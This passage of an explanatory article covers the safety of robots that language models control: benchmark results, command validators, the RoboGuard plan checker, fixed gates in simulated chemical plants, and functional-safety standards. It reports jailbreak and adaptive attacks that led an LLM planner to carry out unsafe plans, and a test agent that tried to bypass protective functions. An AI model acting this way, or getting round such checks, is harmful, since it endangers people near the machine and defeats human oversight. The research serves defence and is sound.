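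Scores also fell when the models watched a video instead of reading a description, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the last moment for intervention by an average of 0.75 seconds. The invented hospital robot travels 60 cm in that time. Violation rates for physical limits ranged from 38.6% to 75%.

### Results for the 2026 models

Newer models do much better on some of these tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models that DeepMind announced on 30 July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that moves the robot, and a smaller VLA runs on the robot's own computer. The third, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is the planner. It talks to people, breaks a task into steps and passes each step to a VLA or another tool.

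The published safety results concern the planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following physical safety constraints and detecting people nearby. The percentages below come from DeepMind's launch material, as reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article on the website of the software company eesel.

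| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The improvement from ER 1.6 to ER 2 took less than four months, which is strong evidence that a new model can behave far more safely on the same test. DeepMind built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model. The fast models of 2025 generally scored below the larger ones, so speed and safe judgement now seem easier to combine.

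The older model's score gives buyers reason for caution. In April, Graesser and Xu (2026) called that model DeepMind's "safest robotics model to date" in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. It improved on earlier versions, but in July's comparison it followed safety instructions less than half the time, and two general-purpose models did far better.

DeepMind ran these tests on its own models, and a score of 93% still means seven wrong answers in a hundred. The score doesn't distinguish between missing a person who is there, which could lead to an injury, and detecting a person who isn't, which only stops the work.

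DeepMind introduced a further benchmark with the July models, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the model as the agent in charge of a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it covers four abilities, which the hospital robot can illustrate:

- refusing tasks that break operating limits, such as a load that is too heavy;
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
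- keeping the VLA from attempting tasks it probably can't do, such as picking up a broken syringe when it has never practised this;
- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear, as when two patients have the same surname.

This is closer to what a robot has to do than answering questions about injuries. The launch posts give no scores for it and refer readers to a separate safety report. Hansen and Xu write that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear, but they don't give the number of trials.

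### What DeepMind adds outside the model

Google DeepMind doesn't rely on training alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. The physical safeguards include collision avoidance and limits on force.

The Robot Report writes that Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) triggers the robot's onboard safety systems when needed. If collision avoidance starts only when the model triggers it, a person the model fails to detect is unprotected unless a separate safety function, such as a laser scanner, stops the robot.

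DeepMind's safety page describes the models' ability to stop when people enter the work area as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the new planner, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transportation. So the invented hospital could not base its safety case on this model's judgement, despite the high scores.

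### Does training create a barrier?

Kim and colleagues object that training puts no boundary between the model's decision and the robot's movement that every command must pass. The way a language model produces text shows why. At each step it gives every possible next token (a word, part of a word or number) a score z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Training can give a harmful token a very low score, but its probability never reaches zero because e^z is positive for any finite score z. Software can discard unlikely tokens or always choose the most likely one, but an unfamiliar scene or a reworded request changes the scores and may make the harmful token the most likely. A check that accepts only speeds from 0 to 0.8 m/s rejects a command of 2.5 m/s regardless of the probability the model gave it.

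Training is also least effective at preventing catastrophic failures because, as Kim and colleagues point out, real-world data rarely contain them. DeepMind partly fills this gap by using hospital reports, but those reports describe accidents in ordinary life. A robot can injure people in other ways, for example by gripping a frail person's arm too hard.

*LEASH* (2026) tested six models as robot agents on a benchmark of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, and found harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. The worst model caused harm more than eight times as often as the best, so the choice of model matters, but even the best rate is too high for a machine that works among people. The tasks were designed to expose risks, so the rates don't predict how often harm would occur in ordinary use. Adding an external safety layer reduced the harm rates.

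Defenders of training can reply that external checks miss cases too. Kim and colleagues concede that a filter that enforces physical limits can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Such filters also need a definition of unsafe states and an accurate model of how the robot moves. When no rule covers a hazard, the model's own judgement may be the only protection.

Training a model to behave safely also reduces the number of harmful commands that reach the validator. Suppose a model proposes a harmful command on one task in 100 and the validator misses one in ten of these. A harmful command then gets through on one task in 1,000. If training cuts harmful proposals to one task in 1,000, the same validator lets one through on only one task in 10,000. The real gain may be smaller, because training could remove the obvious errors first and leave those that the validator also tends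 to miss.

This is a good argument for training models well, but it doesn't refute the objection. When engineers can express a hazard as a limit, such as a maximum speed, a check takes few resources and gives the same result every time, so they have little reason to depend on training. The case for training is much stronger for the toy on the stove or the child with the pill, where a fixed limit offers no protection.

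### From a model's score to a working robot

Benchmark scores help engineers choose between models and notice when an update has made one worse. They can also show where a model needs additional safeguards. Among the types of physical limit in ASIMOV-2.0, the leading models of 2025 had their highest violation rate on the shape and type of the robot's gripper, so an engineer might add a fixed rule about what the gripper can hold.

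A multiple-choice test question about injuries reveals that there is a danger to find, but a deployed robot has to notice the danger without that cue while doing another task, such as carrying supplies.

The robot may also see less than the test shows. Utomo reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one camera image per second. If a person walks at 1.4 m/s towards a robot moving towards them at 0.8 m/s, they get 2.2 metres closer between one image and the next. Someone two metres away in one image could collide with the robot before the next image arrives, even if the model judges every image correctly.

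A safe decision also doesn't guarantee a safe movement. Utomo reports that in DeepMind's own tests, Gemini Robotics 2 successfully picked objects up from the floor 45.7% of the time. A robot might rightly decide to take a glass away from a child and then drop it at the child's feet. Benchmarks for the planner don't measure such failures, or how far a loaded robot travels on a wet floor after it brakes.

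A score also applies only to the model version that was tested. DeepMind scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August 2026, less than five months after its release. Anyone who had tested a robot with it would have had to switch models and test again.

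## The view that every command should be checked outside the model

When the hospital replaces its robot's model, it has to test the new model's judgement from the beginning. The speed check needs much less work, because it rejects a 2.5 m/s command whichever model sent it. This is one reason some engineers want a separate program to check every command and to count as a safety control.

Their argument has four premises:

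1. Nobody can show that a language model will never issue a hazardous command.
2. The command is the last point before motion at which a program can read what the machine is about to do.
3. A validator can be much simpler than the model, so engineers can specify and test it.
4. If the risk assessment relies on the validator to prevent harm, engineers must manage it as a safety control.

### Limits to testing the model

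A test covers only the requests and scenes that somebody included. If the hospital has 200 destinations, 50 ways of phrasing an order and 1,000 different corridor scenes, there are ten million combinations, and testing them at one second each would take almost four months. Even then, the model might answer differently the next time, and the tests would have to be repeated for each new version.

Similarly, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that training examples cover only a tiny part of the situations a system can meet when it talks with people in homes and schools.

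Safety engineering accepts small failure rates, so it is too strict to require proof that a model will never make a dangerous mistake. Hospitals employ human porters without such proof. A more defensible argument for checking every command is that nobody can show that a model's hazardous commands are rare enough, given the harm they could cause. Test results might be enough evidence for a light robot that can only bump into people slowly, but they are much less likely to be enough for a model that can open a valve and release toxic gas.

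A model that can choose only among harmless skills also can't issue a hazardous command. But then the safety comes from the list of skills, which something outside the model has to enforce.

### The command as the last readable point

The wording of a request often reveals little about the movement it will cause. *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, Julio's post on a forum for robot developers, describes a validator that ignores the instruction and compares each proposed action with the device's declared limits. An engineer who replied had tested 50 pairs of instructions that differed only in phrasing. In 44 pairs, the rewording moved the robot's behaviour outside its safe limits, although the instruction never looked unsafe. These are forum posts without published data, but they agree with the research on rewording that Huang and colleagues cite.

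A command contains the speed or destination the model chose, so a program can compare it with a limit. This works well when the model calls named skills, but less well for a vision-language-action (VLA) model that outputs only movements.

Harm can also be prevented after the last point where a command can be read, because brakes and laser scanners act later. A safe command can still lead to an unsafe result. The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* represents the command separately from what the equipment does. In one fault, the valve that vents hydrogen can open to only 20%, even if the safety logic orders it to open fully. A validator that approved the order could not detect that the gas was still trapped unless it also measured the pressure.

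### A simpler validator

A tester can cover every case that the hospital's speed check distinguishes, which nobody can do for a model with billions of parameters. The check compares one number with two limits, so the tester only needs to try values on either side of each limit, a missing value and the special value "not a number".

The check is simple because it ignores nearly everything in the corridor. A validator that must detect a patient leaning on the tray probably needs a trained model of its own. The premise is therefore true of limits and lists, but it becomes doubtful as validators have to interpret more of the scene. Much of the disagreement about validators is over how much they can interpret before they become as hard to test as the model.

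### What safety-control status adds

The fourth premise is true almost by definition, because a safety control is a measure that the risk assessment relies on. An engineer can accept it and still decide to rely on the brakes instead of the validator. If the hospital does rely on its speed check, the check becomes a safety control, which brings duties that don't apply to ordinary software.

| Duty | What it means for the speed check |
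|---|---|
| Named hazard | The robot hits a patient in a corridor |
| Requirement | No command below 0 or above 0.8 m/s reaches the controller by any route |
| Owner | A named engineer answers for the check and approves any exception |
| Tests | Values around both limits, missing values, and attempts to reach the controller without passing the check |
| Response to failure | If the check crashes or doesn't answer in time, the robot stops clear of doors and exits |
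| Control of changes | The hospital repeats the tests after changing the model, the message format or the robot's software |

Without these duties, a technician could switch off the check because it was delaying deliveries, and wouldn't have to tell anyone. The requirement also has to cover every route to the controller. If a maintenance laptop can send speed commands directly to the wheels, the robot can still hit a patient at 2.5 m/s even when the check works perfectly.

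Engineers must decide in advance how the machine will respond when a check fails or rejects everything. The plant-control system in *From Detection to Action* (2026) has a safety fallback for when it finds no admissible plan, and it keeps an auditable record of its decisions. Such a record helps the owner find out whether the check has been rejecting dangerous commands or merely inconvenient ones.

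Treating validation as a safety control takes time and money. Every update needs approval and new tests, which is awkward when model developers withdraw a version after a few months. A validator that checks only the command has an advantage here, because its rules can stay the same when the model changes.

### Four kinds of check

Validators range from programs that read only the message to programs that follow a whole plan. The stronger checks need more information, so they can fail in more ways.

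The weakest check is a format check, which requires the expected fields and types of value. Software can enforce the format while the model is writing by ruling out, at each step, every token that would break it, so a malformed message can't arise. As Ramnauth and colleagues point out, this guarantees correct syntax but not correct meaning. It can also hide uncertainty. If the speed field accepts only a number, a model that has no basis for choosing a speed will still produce one. The format should therefore give the model a way to ask a question instead.

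Lists of permitted actions and ranges of permitted values are stronger, because they exclude an invented skill or a speed of 2.5 m/s. But they treat a command the same way in every situation, which can be dangerous. In *OperAItor*, a drum that collected condensed liquid was leaking, and the agent responded by lowering the drum's target level. The action was permitted and the new level was within its range. The plant's controller then drew off more liquid to reach the lower target, and the plant shut down about 23 minutes into the run. Without the agent, it would have run for about 46 minutes.

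A precondition check compares the command with the current state of the machine. A rule against lowering the drum's target level during a leak would have blocked that command, if someone had thought of the rule and an instrument had detected the leak. Some preconditions are limits computed from the motion itself, such as a minimum distance from people that increases with the robot's speed.

Engineers who can't list every precondition can simulate the command first. One validator in *OperAItor* copies the state of the plant, simulates the next 30 minutes under each proposal and compares the outcome with doing nothing. In the leak case, the proposal it selected reduced the plant's throughput and raised a temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. However, the validator had a perfect copy of the simulated plant, and no such copy exists for a real one.

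*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) also uses a simulation to screen an LLM's proposals. It contrasts this with a ventilation system by Nogueira and Skogestad, in which fixed priorities settle every conflict between constraints, whatever the LLM proposes. Forecast errors can't affect the fixed priorities, but a simulation can reveal a consequence that the priorities don't account for.

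The strongest of the four kinds applies rules to a whole sequence of actions. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas, 2025) describes the permitted behaviour of a plant as a state machine (a list of states and the allowed moves between them) and checks each step of a proposed sequence against it. In the hospital, such a check could let the robot visit two rooms in one order but not the reverse.

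Any of these checks can also stop a safe command. The engineer who replied to Julio reported that one safety test raised an alarm in about 4% of harmless episodes. If the hospital robot ran 200 errands a day, a check with that rate would needlessly interrupt eight of them. Staff who have to rescue a stationary robot eight times a day may well look for a way around the check.

### How RoboGuard applies rules to a whole plan

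*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequence check called RoboGuard. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general safety rules in ordinary language and describes what the robot can do. RoboGuard then turns these rules into specific ones for the robot's current surroundings and checks the planner's proposal against them.

For example, suppose one of the hospital's rules is "Do not carry infection to vulnerable patients." The robot's map is a graph of places, objects and people and the connections between them. It shows a patient with a contagious disease in room 9 and transplant patients with weak immune systems in ward 3.

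A language model reads the rule and the map and reasons step by step about how the rule applies. Ravichandran and colleagues call this model the "root of trust". It never receives the user's request, so nobody can talk it out of a rule through the robot's ordinary conversation. In this case it might write:

G( goto(room_9) → G ¬goto(ward_3) )

This formula is in temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must always, eventually or never happen. G means "at this step and at every later one", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The formula means that if the robot ever goes to room 9, it must not go to ward 3 afterwards. RoboGuard writes a formula for each rule and joins them with "and", so a plan has to satisfy them all.

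A conventional program then turns the combined formula into a state machine. The infection rule needs three states: "clean", "exposed" and "violation". Suppose the planner proposes visits to room 9, the store and ward 3, in that order. The robot starts clean, becomes exposed in room 9, is still exposed at the store and reaches a violation at ward 3, so RoboGuard rejects the plan. If the planner reverses the order, the robot visits ward 3 while it is still clean and ends the trip exposed in room 9, which breaks no rule, so the plan goes ahead unchanged. A check on single commands would have passed both plans because none of the three visits is forbidden on its own.

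When a plan fails the safety check, RoboGuard replaces it with the safety specification, and the robot may then do only what satisfies that specification. Ravichandran and colleagues say the aim is to follow the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns only the proposed plan or the safety specification. It has no step that would look for the reversed order and complete all three visits.

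The researchers prove that the result always satisfies the specification, whatever the planner proposed. This is a much firmer guarantee than a trained model can offer, but it covers only the formulas. If the map doesn't record that the patient in room 9 is contagious, the root-of-trust model lacks the information it needs to write the infection formula. The robot can then carry the disease to ward 3 even though RoboGuard has correctly proved that its plan satisfies the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant.

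The researchers tested RoboGuard on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with a planner based on GPT-4o, in simulation and in the real world. The settings were an office building's interior and the grounds of an office park, and the researchers varied the contents of these settings in simulation. They focused on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, because they consider these the worst case.

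RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to below 2.5%, without reducing the robot's performance on safe plans. The project's web page, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), gives the lower figure as under 3%. RoboGuard also remained effective against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the method to get past the guard.

This is strong evidence that rules on whole plans can stop a planner that an attacker has taken over. The 92.3% comes from deliberate attacks, so it doesn't estimate how often the robot would be dangerous in ordinary use. The experiments also used only one planner. The researchers argue that RoboGuard's design lets it work with any planner, which is plausible, but a planner that outputs only joint movements would give it no named actions to check.

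RoboGuard takes more computation than a speed check because a second language model has to read the map and reason through the rules while the robot is working. Ravichandran and colleagues consider the system resource-efficient. They also found that step-by-step reasoning greatly improved its results, so an engineer who shortened the reasoning to save time would give up some of the protection.

RoboGuard also complicates the premise about simplicity. The program that compares the plan with the formulas is small enough to specify and prove correct, but a large language model writes the formulas, and the hospital would have to test that model much as it tests the planner.

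### Fixed checks in process plants

Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, keeps language models out of the check altogether. In his system, an LLM observes the plant and proposes actions, and fixed programs decide whether to carry them out. They compare each proposal with the piping and instrumentation diagram, the engineering drawing that shows how a plant's pipes, valves and instruments connect. The programs ask:

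- whether the device in the proposal exists;
- whether anyone can operate it;
- whether the proposal agrees with the position the device takes when it fails;
- what the action would affect downstream.

They also compare the proposal with a list of forbidden actions for the situation.

Schall tested the system on five simulated scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a standard test since 1993. Across 50 runs, the LLMs proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of cases, and the fixed checks caught every invalid proposal in the categories they covered. They also caught every covered error in a separate test with 43 specially written proposals.

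The covered categories are proposals that conflict with the diagram and proposals on the forbidden list. A perfect score on these is less surprising than it sounds. A spelling checker that flags every word missing from its dictionary will catch all such words, but it will still accept "form" where the writer meant "from". Let c be the share of all dangerous proposals that fall into the covered categories, and r the share of those that the checks catch. The share of dangerous proposals that get through is then

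1 − c · r

Schall found r = 1 in his tests, so the share of dangerous proposals that gets through is 1 − c. That is one in ten if the categories cover 90% of the dangerous proposals, and half if they cover half. The value of c depends on how well engineers foresaw what could go wrong in a particular plant, and a test restricted to the covered categories can't measure it.

The result is still useful because a safety control needs evidence that it does what its specification requires. Programs often fail to do this, but Schall's checks did it every time. Without the checks, a plant following the LLM's advice would have received an unsafe instruction in up to 70% of runs.

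Checks can miss hazards outside the categories they cover, as the leaking drum shows. The agent's command named a real controller and a permitted value, so a check on names and permissions would have passed it. A forbidden list would have helped only if its author had thought about leaks.

*OperAItor* makes a broader comparison because it measures what happened to the plant as well as whether the checks caught known errors. The researchers ran 20 fault scenarios with five ways of validating an agent's commands. All five included a basic check on format, permitted actions and ranges. The second added a language model as a judge, and the third used the 30-minute simulation. The fourth used fixed gates from ADMIT, the framework behind *ADMITBench*, and the fifth combined the gates with a simulation.

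The gates require a written record for each command that names the hazard, cites evidence from a trusted log and lists the procedure steps the agent followed. The agent must also be authorized to take the action in the plant's current operating mode. A diagnosis by the LLM doesn't count as evidence, so the agent can't justify a command with something it made up.

The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped. With no agent, it stopped in 18.

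| Model that proposed the commands | Basic check only | LLM judge | Simulation | Fixed gates | Gates and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The fixed gates did at least as well as the simulation in four of the five rows, which supports the view that a check can be useful without a detailed model of the plant. The gates made the largest difference for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. In four scenarios with a failed pump, this model did nothing under the basic check, but with the gates it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The required record and the feedback on rejected proposals may have guided it to the right action, so blocking bad commands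 may not be the main reason the gates helped.

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. The arrangements also differed in how the agent planned, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the check. A plant stop usually means that one of the plant's independent protective functions acted before the process left its limits, and it is not an accident. The table therefore shows how well the checks kept the plant running, but it is little evidence of how well they would protect people without those functions.

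Stronger checks were also slower. When GPT-5 nano made decisions after new events, they took an average of 8 seconds with the basic check, 28 seconds with the fixed gates and 118 seconds with the simulation. The researchers paused the simulated plant during each decision, so the delays did no harm in the tests, but a real plant would keep changing. One failed pump shut down the simulated plant in about seven minutes, and a two-minute decision would use more than a quarter of that time.

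The researchers also tested the gates with an agent that submitted deliberately inadmissible proposals, and the gates blocked it in 12 of 20 cases. Four of these were attempts to bypass a protective function, six lacked evidence and two left out steps in the procedure. The researchers don't treat this as an estimate of safety, and they note that the gates show compliance with the written policy but not that the policy is right. The hospital's speed check has the same limitation. It can enforce 0.8 m/s perfectly, but someone must separately establish that this is slow enough near a patient with a walking frame.

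### Separate gates for decisions and for motion

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), several of whom had earlier developed RoboGuard, argue in *Beyond alignment* that AI-enabled robots need layered guardrails that take account of context, because people can trick the robots into unsafe actions.

Kim and colleagues describe such an arrangement in more detail, defining a modular guardrail as a set of checks that every plan and command must pass before it reaches the robot's hardware. The guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible, so that engineers can test it separately and a fault in the model is less likely to affect it. Each part of the guardrail should have its own task, so that engineers can replace one part without retesting all the others from scratch.

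The decision gate checks whether a plan makes sense in context. It can reject the plan, ask the model for another or ask the user what they meant. The action gate checks the resulting movements and can slow the robot, change its path or stop it. Kim and colleagues separate the two because the dangers differ in kind and speed. A language model might recognise a dangerous handover of a knife that a collision filter would miss, but it is too slow to prevent a collision with a person who steps in front of the robot. A plan can also become dangerous a few seconds after the decision gate approves it, if the robot slips or somebody moves.

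Two strict gates can cause trouble if they work independently. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with the rule "no hot objects near children" would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its gripper while the child kept approaching. Kim and colleagues propose that the decision gate let the robot continue if the action gate can keep it far enough from the child. Because the pan is hot, the action gate would increase the required distance from 0.3 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision, to 1 metre. The robot would slow down, take another route and put the pan somewhere farther from the child.

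The example is a good argument against treating every rejection as safe. It also shows that the gates depend on each other, because the decision gate's approval is only as reliable as the action gate's ability to keep that metre of distance. Engineers would have to test the two together as well as separately, which loses some of the simplicity expected from a modular design.

Kim and colleagues claim that modular guardrails are necessary for robots in open environments. They support the claim with reasoning and examples, not measurements of injuries or failures, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists the work as a position paper. The examples make a convincing case that no single filter can deal with both the knife and the collision, but they don't show that two gates are enough or that every robot needs both. A robot that moves boxes inside a locked cage may need little more than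 limits on its motion.

Kim and colleagues also acknowledge two practical problems. If the guardrail uses a language model, that model may have learned from the same data as the planner and make the same mistakes. A large model in the decision gate may also take too long to answer. To handle the delay, they suggest that the action gate apply cautious limits until the decision gate answers. For example, the hospital robot could move forward at 0.2 m/s while it waits, as long as the corridor ahead is clear.

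## The view that only conventional safety functions should carry the safety claim

Some engineers think a robot should have sensors, brakes and a simple controller that receive nothing from the language model and can keep people safe on their own. They would keep the validator, because it stops many bad commands early, but they would design the rest of the robot as if the validator didn't exist. Suppose a faulty update makes the hospital robot's validator pass every message it receives. If the robot could then hit a patient at 2.5 m/s, the patients' safety depended on the validator, and these engineers think nobody should build a robot like that.

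The dispute is about safety credit, the amount of risk reduction that a risk assessment attributes to a measure. On this view, a validator makes the machine more reliable but receives no safety credit.

### Why a validator would earn no credit

A validator checks the commands it receives for the robot, while a speed monitor on the wheels measures how fast the robot is moving. Commands from a maintenance laptop can bypass the validator but not the monitor, which measures wheel speed regardless of where a command came from. The monitor also reacts if the command was a correct 0.8 m/s but the loaded robot rolls down a ramp faster than that.

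The monitor's requirements don't depend on the model. Engineers can assume that the model always commands full speed and still work out how fast a 100 kg robot may move near patients. A validator's value is harder to state because it depends on which bad commands the model produces.

Engineers also have more experience with conventional functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) refers to a robust body of knowledge on avoiding systematic failures in systems without AI. A systematic failure comes from an error in design or procedure and recurs under the same conditions. The behaviour of a machine-learning function comes more from data than from a written specification, and a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A trained validator is therefore open to problems that a fixed speed check avoids.

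A further, organisational argument is that once a validator has safety credit, a project short of money can cite it as a reason to fit cheaper brakes or leave out the laser scanner. Withholding that credit removes this reason and lets the validator's owners change it freely. They could add a rule the morning after a near miss without repeating the safety assessment, because nothing in the assessment depends on the validator.

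The simulated plant in *OperAItor* already worked this way, because its protective functions could stop the process whatever the checks had approved.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries gave this view its most prominent support on 3 December 2025, in guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies, including CISA, write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false data that may mislead operators. They recommend error-checking for AI agents to improve the agents' performance.

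The agencies also ask operators of AI-enabled plant to put several measures around the model. Suppose an LLM adjusts the feed rate of a chemical reactor. The operators should:

- log the model's inputs and outputs, under an identity that distinguishes the AI from human users and other machines;
- set safe operating bounds for the equipment, which can also reveal that the model's behaviour has drifted;
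- include points at which a person can intervene, especially if the AI changes the control logic itself;
- return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's outputs fall below a set standard.

Human intervention is the least dependable of these measures when events move fast. The agencies themselves warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Returning to manual control also requires staff who can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies expect them to lose that skill if they rely heavily on AI. Staff would need to practise switching to manual control regularly.

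The guidance is voluntary and rests on the judgement of security and infrastructure experts, without experiments to show how much risk each measure removes. Its sentence about LLMs rules out using a second language model as the safety judge, and raises doubts about RoboGuard, in which a language model writes the safety rules. But a program that compares a speed with 0.8 is not an LLM making a decision, so the guidance leaves open whether a fixed validator can count toward the safety claim.

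### Where AI can sit in relation to a safety function

ISO/IEC cover three arrangements of AI and safety functions in their 2024 report, TR 5469. The hospital could use any of them.

| Arrangement | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| AI works inside a safety function | A neural network recognises a patient in the camera image and triggers the brakes |
| A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls | A monitor removes motor power if the LLM-directed robot goes too fast |
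| AI helps engineers to design a safety function | A language model drafts test cases for the speed monitor, and engineers review them |

The report uses the definition of a safety function in IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. Such a function must achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. "Keep the robot below 0.8 m/s in corridors so that it can't injure a patient in a collision" could qualify because it identifies the event, but "Block unsafe commands" is too vague.

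A fixed speed validator could therefore count as a conventional function guarding AI-controlled equipment, provided that engineers specify it, test it and run it on suitable hardware. The strict view, that no validator should ever count towards the safety claim, goes further than ISO/IEC do. Its supporters can answer that a validator built this way is a conventional safety function, whatever it is called. That seems right, and it means that whether a validator counts depends on how it is engineered, regardless of where it sits in the chain.

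ISO/IEC also repeat an order of priority for reducing risk. Engineers should first make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices (the step that includes functional safety), and only then rely on information for users. If the hospital chose gears and a motor that couldn't drive the robot faster than 0.8 m/s on a level floor, it wouldn't need a validator or a monitor to prevent a 2.5 m/s drive there.

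TR 5469 informs engineers but sets no requirements. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional-safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. A successor, TS 22440, keeps the three arrangements and will have one part with requirements, one with guidance and one with examples. ISO/IEC have brought together experts from their AI and functional-safety committees to write it. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, engineers should use the requirements together with the existing functional-safety standards.

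ISO/IEC is still developing *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the successor to its 2024 report. The comment period on a committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, almost two years after ISO/IEC registered the project, and no later step is recorded. BSI, the British standards body, still lists the 2024 report as current.

### A controller that limits speed and removes power

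The hospital could fit its robot with a safety-rated controller, a small industrial computer designed and assessed against a functional-safety standard. The robot's ordinary software would still steer and choose the speed. The safety controller would only monitor the wheels and the laser scanner, with no connection through which the language model could change its limits.

In a typical design, the controller has two channels, each with its own wheel sensor. Many times a second, it goes through the same steps:

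1. Each channel calculates the robot's speed from its own sensor.
2. The channels compare their results and treat a disagreement as a fault.
3. Each channel compares the speed with the limit.
4. If either channel finds a fault or an excessive speed, the controller orders the drive to brake and then removes power from the motor.

A spring applies the parking brake whenever the power is off, so a broken wire or a flat battery also brakes the robot. Stopping the robot this way doesn't require knowing why it was going too fast.

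A monitor of this kind acts only after the robot has exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.8 m/s, the model commands 2.5 m/s, the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² and the controller takes 0.2 seconds to react. The robot reaches 1.0 m/s before it starts to brake. Engineers must either set the trip point lower or show that a collision at 1.0 m/s is acceptable.

A validator without safety credit is still useful here. It rejects the 2.5 m/s command before the wheels turn, so the robot doesn't accelerate, brake hard and throw the box off its tray. Without the validator, the robot might remain safe but make so many emergency stops that nobody wants to use it.

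### How far the robot travels before it stops

A stop function protects a person only if the robot comes to rest before it reaches them. If the robot moves at speed v, needs a reaction time t and then slows down at a rate a, it travels

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes engage, and the second is the braking distance. The table uses a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s² unless otherwise noted.

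| Case | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.32 m | 0.48 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.50 m | 3.13 m | about 3.6 m |
| 0.8 m/s on a wet floor, deceleration 0.5 m/s² | 0.16 m | 0.64 m | 0.80 m |
| 0.8 m/s, waiting 3 s for a language model | 2.40 m | 0.32 m | 2.72 m |

The jogging pace is about three times the speed limit, but it makes the stopping distance more than seven times as long. The last row uses ROSClaw's longest reported response time and shows why a protective stop shouldn't wait for the model.

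The scanner's detection distance must also account for people's movement. At 0.8 m/s, the robot takes one second to react and stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 metres in that time. The scanner must therefore detect the person at least 1.9 metres away. In a busy corridor, a robot that stopped whenever someone came within that distance would stand still for much of the day.

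The robot could slow down when people are near. At 0.3 m/s, it would stop within about 11 cm in half a second, during which the person would walk 70 cm, so a detection distance of 0.8 metres would be enough. The permitted speed would then depend on the distance to the nearest person, so the controller would have to calculate it continually while the robot drives.

### Motion limits computed during operation

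*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues) describes safety filters, which monitor a controller's proposed actions and replace those that would lead to a violation. Reachability analysis and control barrier functions are two established ways to build them.

#### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates all the states that a machine could enter, allowing for errors in measurement and control. If R_k is the set of possible states at step k, the next set is

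R_(k+1) = { f(x, u) + w : x in R_k, w in W }

Here f describes how the machine responds to command u from state x, and W contains every disturbance the engineers allow for, such as wheel slip. If no set touches an obstacle, no disturbance in W can cause a collision.

For example, suppose the hospital robot's position is known to within 5 cm and its true speed is between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s. After two seconds it will be between 1.35 and 1.85 metres ahead. If a bed stands 1.8 metres ahead, the filter rejects the plan, although the robot would most likely have travelled only 1.6 metres.

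*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to robots that GPT-4o steered by writing speeds and turning rates. Engineers often lack an accurate f for a real robot, so the researchers estimated the sets from 600 recorded steps of driving in an empty space and enlarged each set to cover the uncertainty.

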